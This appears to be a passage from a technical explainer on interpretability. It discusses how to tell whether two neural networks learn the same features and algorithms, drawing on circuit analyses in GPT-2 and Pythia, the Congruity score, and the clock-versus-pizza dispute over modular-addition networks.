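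In this example, ρ is also the cosine between the two networks' gradients, because each network's output is a multiple of its single hidden feature and its input gradient points along that feature's direction. The inputs vary in every direction, so none of the difference between the gradients is off-manifold. Different gradients here show that the networks learned different features, and the networks' outputs differ on typical inputs.

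Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in ReLU networks and in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained pairs of convolutional networks on non-overlapping sets of images, starting from the same weights, and replaced some labels with random ones. More label noise made the last hidden layers less alike, and they were least alike near the point where the networks could only just fit all their training examples.

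Umar and Laio emphasize that similarity can change while accuracy stays the same. In the linear model with α > 1, the similarity depends on the SNR but the error doesn't. This seems to be because they use absolute error. Relative to the variance of the signal, the error is e = 1/(SNR·(α − 1)), and the formula for the correlation becomes ρ = 1/(1 + e), so networks with lower relative error are also more similar.

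### Using matched features to explain a gradient difference

Once we have matched two networks' features, we can use the chain rule to separate the sources of a difference between their gradients. Let φᵢ and ψᵢ be the i-th matched features of networks A and B, rescaled to the same size, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the derivatives of the two outputs with respect to them. If every feature has a partner, then

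∇f_A − ∇f_B = Σᵢ aᵢ(∇φᵢ − ∇ψᵢ) + Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)∇ψᵢ.

The first sum comes from differences in how the features respond to the input, and the second from differences in the readouts.

Suppose every realistic input has x₁ = x₂ and |x₃| < |x₁|. Network A has the features (x₁, x₃) and readout weights (1, 1), while network B has the features (x₂, x₃) and readout weights (1, 0.5). On realistic inputs, the networks' outputs always have the same sign and their features have identical values. Their gradients are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0.5), which differ by (1, −1, 0.5). The part (1, −1, 0) comes from how the features differ on unrealistic inputs, and the part (0, 0, 0.5) comes from the readout weights.

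For real networks, the decomposition would also have terms for unmatched features and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, the autoencoders failed to reconstruct about 11% of the variance, and the output may depend on that part more than its size suggests. The decomposition also doesn't show how the earlier layers compute the features.

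## Testing whether two networks carry out the same algorithm

Two networks can share every feature and still combine them in different steps. Suppose both contain a unit u that measures how dark a picture is, and a unit v in the next layer that copies u. Network A outputs v, while Network B outputs u through a connection that skips v's layer and doesn't use v. The two networks have the same activations, output and input gradient for every picture, and stitching one to the other would succeed.

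We can tell A and B apart by intervening, which means setting a unit to a value that the input would not have produced and recording the output. If u is 1 and we set v to 0, A's output drops to 0 while B's stays at 1. The circuit, which is the part of the network that produces the output, runs from u through v in A and directly from u in B. It is less clear whether A and B also use different algorithms, since copying a number adds nothing to the calculation.

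### Circuits in language models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define a circuit as the smallest part of a network that reproduces its behaviour on a task. In one task, the network should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they run the network on this sentence but replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the network still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the circuit alone is enough to produce the behaviour. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the network's performance, so some of the performance may depend on parts outside it.

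A circuit can change while the algorithm it carries out stays the same. Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia language models through training. In Pythia-160M, one attention head (a component that moves information between words) began copying the correct name after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and by the researchers' measures the algorithm's main steps did not change.

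Two circuits can share most of their components and still carry out different algorithms. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the John and Mary task with a question about the colours of objects. In GPT-2 Medium, the two tasks shared 25 of 32 important heads, but their algorithms differed in one step.

### One network, several algorithms

Even a single network can contain more than one algorithm for a task. Suppose the task is to decide whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. One network calculates

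f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which looks for an input that is on while the other is off. Another calculates

f₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

which counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. A third network contains all four hidden units and outputs the average, f₃ = (f₁ + f₂)/2.

All three networks output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they don't. With either pair of hidden units removed, the averaging network, f₃, still outputs 0.5 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise, so either pair is enough to distinguish the two cases. Thus f₃ shares one algorithm with f₁ and another with f₂, although f₁ and f₂ do not share one. At (0.9, 0), near the input (1, 0), the gradients are (1, −1) for f₁, (1, 1) for f₂ and (1, 0) for f₃. Sun and Toneva use the same construction to prove that for any two networks with equal outputs, there is a third that contains the circuits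 of both.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that ordinary training also produces networks with many valid explanations. They trained a network on this task that was small enough to check every possible circuit, with two hidden layers of three units. In one such network, 85 circuits gave the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found about 536 on average. One unit can have several readings. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs has the values 0, 1 and 2, so it is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

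They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units whose states matched each algorithm's steps under every intervention. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its units.

This non-identifiability grew with network size, and the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The counts include many near-duplicates, since a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the choice to one. They acknowledge that these networks are very different from large language models, though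 they also found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Comparing one explanation per network can't settle whether two networks use the same algorithm. If two researchers each explained exact copies of the same network, they would probably choose different explanations, and could wrongly conclude that the copies work differently. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps us predict and control the network. On that view, we can ask whether an explanation that predicts the effects of interventions in one network also does so in the other.

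### Comparing sets of networks with Congruity

Sun and Toneva compare sets of networks to avoid having to choose one explanation. They call two algorithms interpretively equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so their method, Congruity, samples some. It does not require a description of either algorithm.

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Each variant should still carry out the original algorithm.
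2. Take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, and measure the distances between their hidden activations. The distance is the error that remains after the best linear map from one network's activations to the other's, in whichever direction fits worse.
3. Record whether the first variant of network 1 is at least as close to the other variant of network 1 as to the variant of network 2.
4. Do the same with the networks exchanged, and repeat with new variants.

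Let p₁ be the share of rounds in which network 1's variants are closer to each other, and p₂ the same share for network 2. The score is

Congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each share is about ½ and the score is about 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. Shares of 0.9 and 0.9 give a score of 0.2.

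A weakness of the formula is that shares of 1 and 0 also give a score of 1. This could happen if network 1's variants lay close together in the middle of network 2's widely scattered ones. Network 1's variants would then always be closest to each other, while network 2's would always be closer to network 1's than to each other. The score would count the two networks as the same even though the distances separate them perfectly. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal such cases.

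### Six procedures with a known answer

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on the six procedures described earlier, which check that a list contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and differ in how they check the result. For example, one checks that the gaps between neighbouring numbers are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two use counting. One of these replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for duplicates.

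Pairs of networks scored high when they used the same procedure and lower when they used different ones. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The 0.43 seems to include comparisons of each procedure with itself. If those score close to 1, the average between different sorting procedures is about 0.24.

Sun and Toneva suggest that the score could also measure how similar two algorithms are, but intermediate values are hard to interpret. In a later experiment, they compared GPT-2's next-word prediction with its labelling of parts of speech, and the baseline score for all types of word was 0.48.

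The calibration may also make the task look easier than it is. Sun and Toneva wrote each procedure as a program, compiled the program into a transformer, and trained 100 networks of different sizes to respond to interventions as the compiled transformer did. This training encourages similar internal states, so networks that learn the same algorithm from examples alone might be less alike.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

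They then applied Congruity to the John and Mary task, using GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. The circuits differ partly in the effect of copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared. Tigges and colleagues report that these heads work against the correct name in the original GPT-2 circuit, but help in Pythia by making the wrong name less likely.

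For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with their outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. They measured distances on 200 sentences. The average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other.

We would expect this pattern if the score detects the algorithm, but all the Pythia models also have the same type of architecture and learned from the same data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A more convincing test would compare models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one.

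Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium also had an unexpectedly high score as a pair, as did Pythia-410M and GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but speculate that the heads that copy the correct name may work similarly in these models.

The method also requires knowing which components don't matter. Sun and Toneva argue that finding these is much easier than finding a minimal circuit, but in this experiment they relied on circuits earlier studies had identified. Testing components one at a time could be misleading if another component takes over when one fails. Tigges and colleagues think such self-repair may have kept performance stable when heads changed roles during training.

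### Choosing a level of detail

The answer also depends on how much detail we include in an algorithm. Sun and Toneva show that if we describe networks only as taking an input and giving an answer, all networks with equal outputs use the same algorithm. Almost no two networks do if we include their individual weights. In Sun and Toneva's method, we set the level of detail by choosing which alterations to make, since whatever we change when making variants counts as irrelevant to the algorithm.

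Tigges and colleagues found the same main steps in Pythia models of different sizes, but Pythia-160M's circuit lacked the heads that detect repeated words, which the larger models' circuits included. Whether Pythia-160M uses the same algorithm as the larger models depends on whether those heads count as a separate step. Researchers have had a similar dispute over networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

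### What noise fixes in a linear network

Congruity is measured from activations, so we need to know how closely activations are tied to the function a network computes. Braun and colleagues worked this out exactly for two-layer linear networks by describing all the weights that fit the training data as well as possible. The hidden layer has to carry the input directions that the output depends on. It can also carry irrelevant directions in almost any form, as long as the readout cancels them.

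Suppose x₁ and x₂ are unrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is x₁. A compact network has the hidden layer (x₁, 0) and readout weights (1, 0). A mixed network has the hidden layer (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and readout weights (1, −1). Both output x₁ for every input, so they have the same gradient, but no linear map can recover x₂ from the compact network's hidden layer. When Braun and colleagues used linear maps to predict one network's activations from another's, success depended mainly on whether the layers carried irrelevant directions, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

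Noise in the inputs affects the compact and mixed networks equally, because their outputs are the same for every input. Noise in the weights does not. If we add independent noise with a small variance σ² to every weight, the mean squared error is approximately

σ²·(H + R·X),

where H is the mean squared length of the hidden activations, R is the squared length of the readout weights, and X is the mean squared length of the input, here 2. The error is σ²·(1 + 1·2) = 3σ² for the compact network and σ²·(3 + 2·2) = 7σ² for the mixed one. Robustness to weight noise therefore favours small activations and small readout weights, which discourages carrying irrelevant directions. This is why, as mentioned earlier, the solutions most robust to weight noise all share one pattern of similarities between training inputs.

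These solutions can still have different gradients. For example, the earlier functions f_A = x₁ and f_B = −9x₁ + 10x₂ have different gradients but are equal whenever x₁ = x₂. If each network has one hidden unit equal to its output and a readout weight of 1, their activations on the data are identical, and weight noise causes the same error in both. Input noise of variance σ², however, distinguishes them, adding an error of σ² for f_A and 181σ² for f_B.

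Among linear networks that fit the data equally well, those most robust to input noise all have the same gradient. Braun and colleagues also prove that when the inputs vary equally and independently in every direction, the networks most robust to both kinds of noise all have the same pattern of similarities.

ReLU networks trained on MNIST showed similar effects. Rescaling hidden units, duplicating them or adding unused ones left the function unchanged but made the networks more sensitive to weight noise, though duplication had a weaker effect. Changing the first layer's weights only along directions absent from the training images made the networks more sensitive to input noise but did not change their sensitivity to weight noise.

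## Modular addition: different gradients and a dispute over the algorithm

Networks trained on modular addition are small enough that researchers can work out most of what they calculate, but researchers still disagree about which algorithms they use. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded, partly from gradients, that two networks with perfect accuracy use different algorithms. Another group later examined the same two networks and concluded that they use the same algorithm.

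### Two ways to add on a circle

The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 58, and give the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 = 70, which leaves 11. There are 59² = 3,481 possible pairs (a, b), and the network outputs one logit for each possible answer c.

The network first replaces each number with an embedding, a list of values learned in training. These embeddings often place the numbers on a circle:

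E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, each number lies about 6.1° further around the circle than the one before. Most networks have several circles with different frequencies.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. On the circle with k = 1, 40 is at 244.1° and 30 is at 183.1°. The total is 427.1°, or 67.1° after a full turn, which is the position of 11. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply them:

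cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

The embeddings of 40 and 30 are (−0.44, −0.90) and (−1.00, −0.05), and the formulas turn them into (0.39, 0.92), the embedding of 11. The logit for each candidate c is

Q_clock = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead. The midpoint between 40 and 30 is (−0.72, −0.48), inside the circle at 213.6°. For 5 + 6, which is also 11, the midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 33.6°. Doubling either angle gives 67.1°, the position of 11. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like pairs of pizza slices.

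Doubling the angle doesn't require multiplication. ReLU units can calculate absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos(t)| − |sin(t)| is roughly cos(2t). The resulting logit is approximately

Q_pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.86 for 40 and 30, but only 0.03 for 50 and 20, which also add up to 11 but lie almost opposite each other. All the logits for that pair are close to zero, so small errors can change the answer. A network can compensate by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

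### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, each with one attention layer followed by one layer of ReLU units. The first had ordinary, learned attention, whose weights depend on the input. Because these weights multiply the embeddings, attention can supply the products that the clock algorithm uses. The second network had constant attention weights, so its attention could only add the embeddings.

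The first sign of a difference came from a measure they call gradient symmetricity. For a pair (a, b) and a candidate c, they took the gradients of the logit Q with respect to E_a and E_b and calculated the cosine between them, then averaged this cosine over 100 random choices of a, b and c. This measure compares two gradients within one network, whereas the saliency map comparisons described earlier were between networks.

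A pizza's logit depends on the embeddings only through their sum, so its two gradients are equal and the cosine is 1. For the clock, differentiating the product formula gives

∂Q/∂E_a = (cos(w(c − b)), sin(w(c − b))),

∂Q/∂E_b = (cos(w(c − a)), sin(w(c − a))).

The cosine between these is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs.

Their second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b almost determines the correct logit, as it does in the pizza formula.

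| | Exact pizza | Constant attention | Learned attention | Exact clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | undefined |

The last entry is undefined because an exact clock gives every correct answer the same logit, leaving no variation to divide by. If the spread is the same at every difference a − b, a value of 0.17 means that the difference explains about 97% of the variance in the correct logit, and 0.85 means about 28%. The network with constant attention is therefore close to an exact pizza on both measures. The other network is less clearly a clock, since its gradient symmetricity is well above 0.

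Zhong and colleagues also isolated circles by removing everything else from the embeddings. With one circle left, the constant-attention network was right for 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, where the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. The accuracy of the learned-attention network did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% accuracy and the learned-attention network reached 100%.

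For each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% is less surprising given that the two formulas are strongly correlated. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) found that clock-type waves explain 81% of the variance in artificial pizza logits. The evidence for the pizza algorithm is that its formula also explains nearly all the variance that the clock formula leaves unexplained.

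To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention partway between constant and learned. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. The transition was fairly sharp and depended on the network's width. But learned attention doesn't guarantee a clock, because after several tries they trained a wide network with fully learned attention that was a pizza by both measures, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

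Both measures use raw logits, so the logit shift described earlier can change them without changing any probability. The shift doesn't affect the isolated-circle accuracies.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more general algorithm. They based it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only 10 belongs to both groups.

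This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers close together on one circle. Suppose the answer is 11. On the circle with k = 1, the group around 11 is 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. On the circle with k = 17, neighbours differ by 7, so the group is 56, 4, 11, 18 and 25, which has only 11 in common with the first.

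The network doesn't need to form these groups explicitly, because adding the logits from the two circles has the same effect. With the first circle alone, the clock formula gives the right answer a logit of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.994, a gap of 0.006. With both circles, the right answer has a logit of 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 4 and 18, have 1.73, so the gap grows to 0.27.

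More circles widen the gap further. McCracken and colleagues estimate that, for a modulus n, slightly more than ln(n) circles with randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer's logit is below the right one's by about 16% of the maximum. For n = 59, that means five circles. The derivation relies on several approximations, but the number of frequencies in their trained networks grew roughly as the logarithm of n.

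They also found that most units in the first hidden layer fit a simple formula. Before the ReLU, such a unit calculates

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θ_a = wa and θ_b = wb are the positions of the two numbers on a circle, and φ and ψ are fixed shifts called phases. Replacing the units with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% under many training settings, although transformers with more layers needed extra terms after the first layer. In the two networks from the original study, the example units they plotted looked alike once they allowed for frequency.

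The same approach helps explain another finding from 2023. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The rest seemed to contain lines and more complicated curves. McCracken and colleagues traced these shapes to plots that combine a wave from one circle with a wave from another.

McCracken and colleagues write that the same features can come from "very different pizza or clock circuits", and they claim unity only at a more abstract level. At that level, clocks and pizzas both narrow the answer with several circles and combine the results. This similarity does not settle whether they combine a and b in the same way on each circle.

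### The same disc in both networks

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues made the stronger claim that the two attention designs also share their internal representations. They downloaded the two original networks and chose one group of first-layer units from each, all tuned to the same frequency. They then calculated the principal components of the units' weighted sums before the ReLU.

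In both networks, two components explained over 99% of the variance, and the 3,481 pairs filled a disc, which is the arrangement of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses. If the learned-attention network had already added the angles, its pairs would have formed a circle, with all pairs that have the same answer at the same point.

The formula for the units explains the disc. If a unit's two phases are equal, the angle-sum formula gives

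cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b)·cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)·sin φ.

Only the two quantities in brackets depend on the input, and together they are the sum of the embeddings. The group's activations before the ReLU therefore depend only on that sum, however many units it contains, and the pairs form a disc. If the two phases vary independently from unit to unit, the activations depend separately on cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. The pairs then form a torus, the surface of a ring, with one point for each combination of the two angles.

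Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove a version of this result and note that the clock can't occur under its assumptions. But one assumption is that every unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, which already excludes units that depend on a + b. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well real units fit this formula.

According to the paper's appendix, they tested this on more networks by training 703 of each of four kinds: the two attention designs, a network without attention that adds the embeddings, and one that places them side by side. For each hidden unit, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. A unit with equal phases should respond most strongly to a pair with a = b, whereas a pure clock unit would respond equally to all 59 pairs with some particular sum, only one of which has a = b.

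In both attention designs, the strongest responses were concentrated near a = b. The researchers compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was between 0.02 and 0.04 for the two attention designs, and about 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and the concatenating networks. This is good evidence that pure clock units are rare in the first layer, at least under the training settings they used.

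They also compared shapes by counting holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. Across 100 training runs for each design and depth, the first layer usually formed a disc in the adding networks and both attention designs, and a torus in the concatenating networks. Later layers formed discs or circles. Some logits also appeared to form discs, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole.

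They argue that the torus and the disc belong to the same family, because adding the two embeddings turns the torus into the disc. A linear map can reduce the torus's four quantities to the disc's two, but no linear map can recover the original four. Under the linear measures described earlier, the concatenating network's layer therefore contains information that the others lack.

### How the gradients can differ over one disc

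Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated gradient symmetricity, using all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. Adding networks scored high, concatenating networks scored low, and attention networks scored in between. In the appendix text, they describe the two attention designs as "very close to each other under all metrics", but their own table contradicts this. The discrepancy between the two designs' average gradient symmetricities was 0.77, which they label "extremely strong" in the table, compared with 1.38 between adding and concatenating networks. They note in their plot's caption that the measure doesn't always separate the two attention designs, but the designs' gradients clearly differed much more than their units' preferred inputs did.

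The structure of attention can explain this difference, although neither of the two replies gives the following derivation. Suppose a single attention head passes on

r = s·E_a + (1 − s)·E_b,

where s is the weight on the first number, and a hidden unit calculates u·r from its incoming weights u. If s is always ½, the gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are both u/2. If s depends on the embeddings, the product rule adds a term to each:

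∂(u·r)/∂E_a = s·u + (u·(E_a − E_b))·∂s/∂E_a,

∂(u·r)/∂E_b = (1 − s)·u + (u·(E_a − E_b))·∂s/∂E_b.

The first terms both point along u. The added terms come from changes in the attention weight and usually point in different directions. In networks with several heads, like these, even the first terms can point in different directions because each head may weight the two numbers differently. By the chain rule, these differences carry through to the logits.

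The gradients in the constant-attention network are nearly but not exactly equal because a skip connection adds the second embedding to the hidden layer's input again. In Zhong and colleagues' equations, the hidden layer receives E_b + M(E_a + E_b), where the matrix M combines the attention heads. If g is the logit's gradient with respect to this sum, the gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are Mᵀg and Mᵀg + g. They point in almost the same direction when g is small compared with Mᵀg, which fits the measured similarity of 99.37%.

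Learned attention can make the gradients differ without changing the disc at all. Take a 12-hour clock face on which 0 has the embedding (1, 0) and 3 has the embedding (0, 1), and let the attention weight be

s = ½ + ½(‖E_a‖² − 1).

All twelve embeddings have length 1, so s is ½ for every pair of numbers and the hidden layer always receives the midpoint. The gradients can still differ. For a = 0, b = 3 and u = (0, 1), they are (−1, ½) and (0, ½), with a cosine of 0.45. With constant attention, both would be (0, ½). The two networks have the same activations for every input and differ only for embeddings that no number has.

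This is an extreme case of the off-manifold problem, because a network for the original task receives only 59 different embeddings. Two networks can therefore differ in gradient symmetricity even if they carry out the same steps on every input.

The measure also doesn't show whether a network treats the two numbers alike. Swapping a and b doesn't change the result of either formula. Moving either number the same small distance round its circle has the same effect on the clock's logit, which depends only on a + b. The pizza's logit also depends on a − b, so the two moves usually affect it differently. For 2 + 0 on the 12-hour face, moving the 2 forward lowers the pizza's correct logit, and moving the 0 forward raises it. So if we keep only the part of the gradient along the circle, as Anders and colleagues did along the data manifold of images, only the clock looks symmetric.

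Some of the asymmetry in the trained networks probably does reflect what happens on real inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer units in the learned-attention networks also contain a wave that depends on a + b, as a clock requires. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that adds a little of this wave to units that otherwise respond to the sum of the embeddings. They don't measure how much the wave contributes to the gradients.

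High gradient symmetricity is still evidence against the clock's multiplication formula. Zhong and colleagues mainly recommend using the measure this way, since a low value doesn't establish that a network uses the clock algorithm.

### What the outputs still show

The difference in distance irrelevance can't come from off-manifold behaviour, because this measure uses only the logits of real inputs. In the original pair, the correct logit depended largely on a − b in one network but not in the other. The isolated circles also support this, since only the constant-attention network failed on nearly opposite numbers. The two networks therefore compute different functions, although they always choose the same answer.

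If both first layers form a disc, this difference must come from somewhere else. The source could be the small share of variance outside the disc, groups of units that the component analysis didn't cover, or how the later steps use the disc. As in earlier examples, even less than 1% of the variance could affect the output.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the logits of the learned-attention network also depend on a − b. Their evidence is that the total activation of one group of units is highest when a = b and falls as a and b move apart. But they acknowledge that the network never calculates this total. The logits also depend on the readout weights, and the distance irrelevance of 0.85 suggests that most of the dependence on a − b has disappeared by the time the network computes the logits.

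In the networks trained for the later study, the two attention designs differed less in distance irrelevance, with a discrepancy of 0.21. However, the training differed from that of the 2023 experiment. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs, all at once, with strong weight decay, while the later study used 90%, in batches of 59, with a different form of regularisation. Since the 2023 results depended on width and attention strength, these other training settings might also change how often each pattern appears. The analysis of the downloaded networks avoids this problem, but it shows only one group of units from one network of each type.

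Part of the disagreement is about what "clock" and "pizza" mean. Zhong and colleagues define a pizza by the pattern in its outputs and explicitly not by its circuit. They reason that any symmetric combination of the first-order waves in a and b contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), whatever circuit produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify networks by the shape of the first layer. The downloaded learned-attention network can therefore be a clock by its outputs and have a pizza's first layer. Which answer is correct depends on which differences one decides to count, just as the choice of alterations sets the level of detail in Congruity.

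The two replies are also not independent, since all five people who wrote the first are among the seven who wrote the second. Researchers outside this group have not settled the question. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a study of modular multiplication, Nguyen (2026) describes the clock and the pizza as different solutions to the same task, but also cites the approximate Chinese Remainder account.

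Sager and colleagues measured distance irrelevance in networks trained with many different learning rules to add numbers modulo 31. Every network scored above 0.97 on this measure. In the networks they tested further, adding pizza-type waves to the clock-type ones explained almost none of the remaining variance in the logits. They concluded that none used the pizza algorithm. But these networks have no attention and receive the two numbers side by side, like the concatenating networks in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus. A torus also produces logits that hardly depend on a − b, so a high distance irrelevance can't distinguish it from a clock. The result also doesn't test whether networks with learned attention form a disc.
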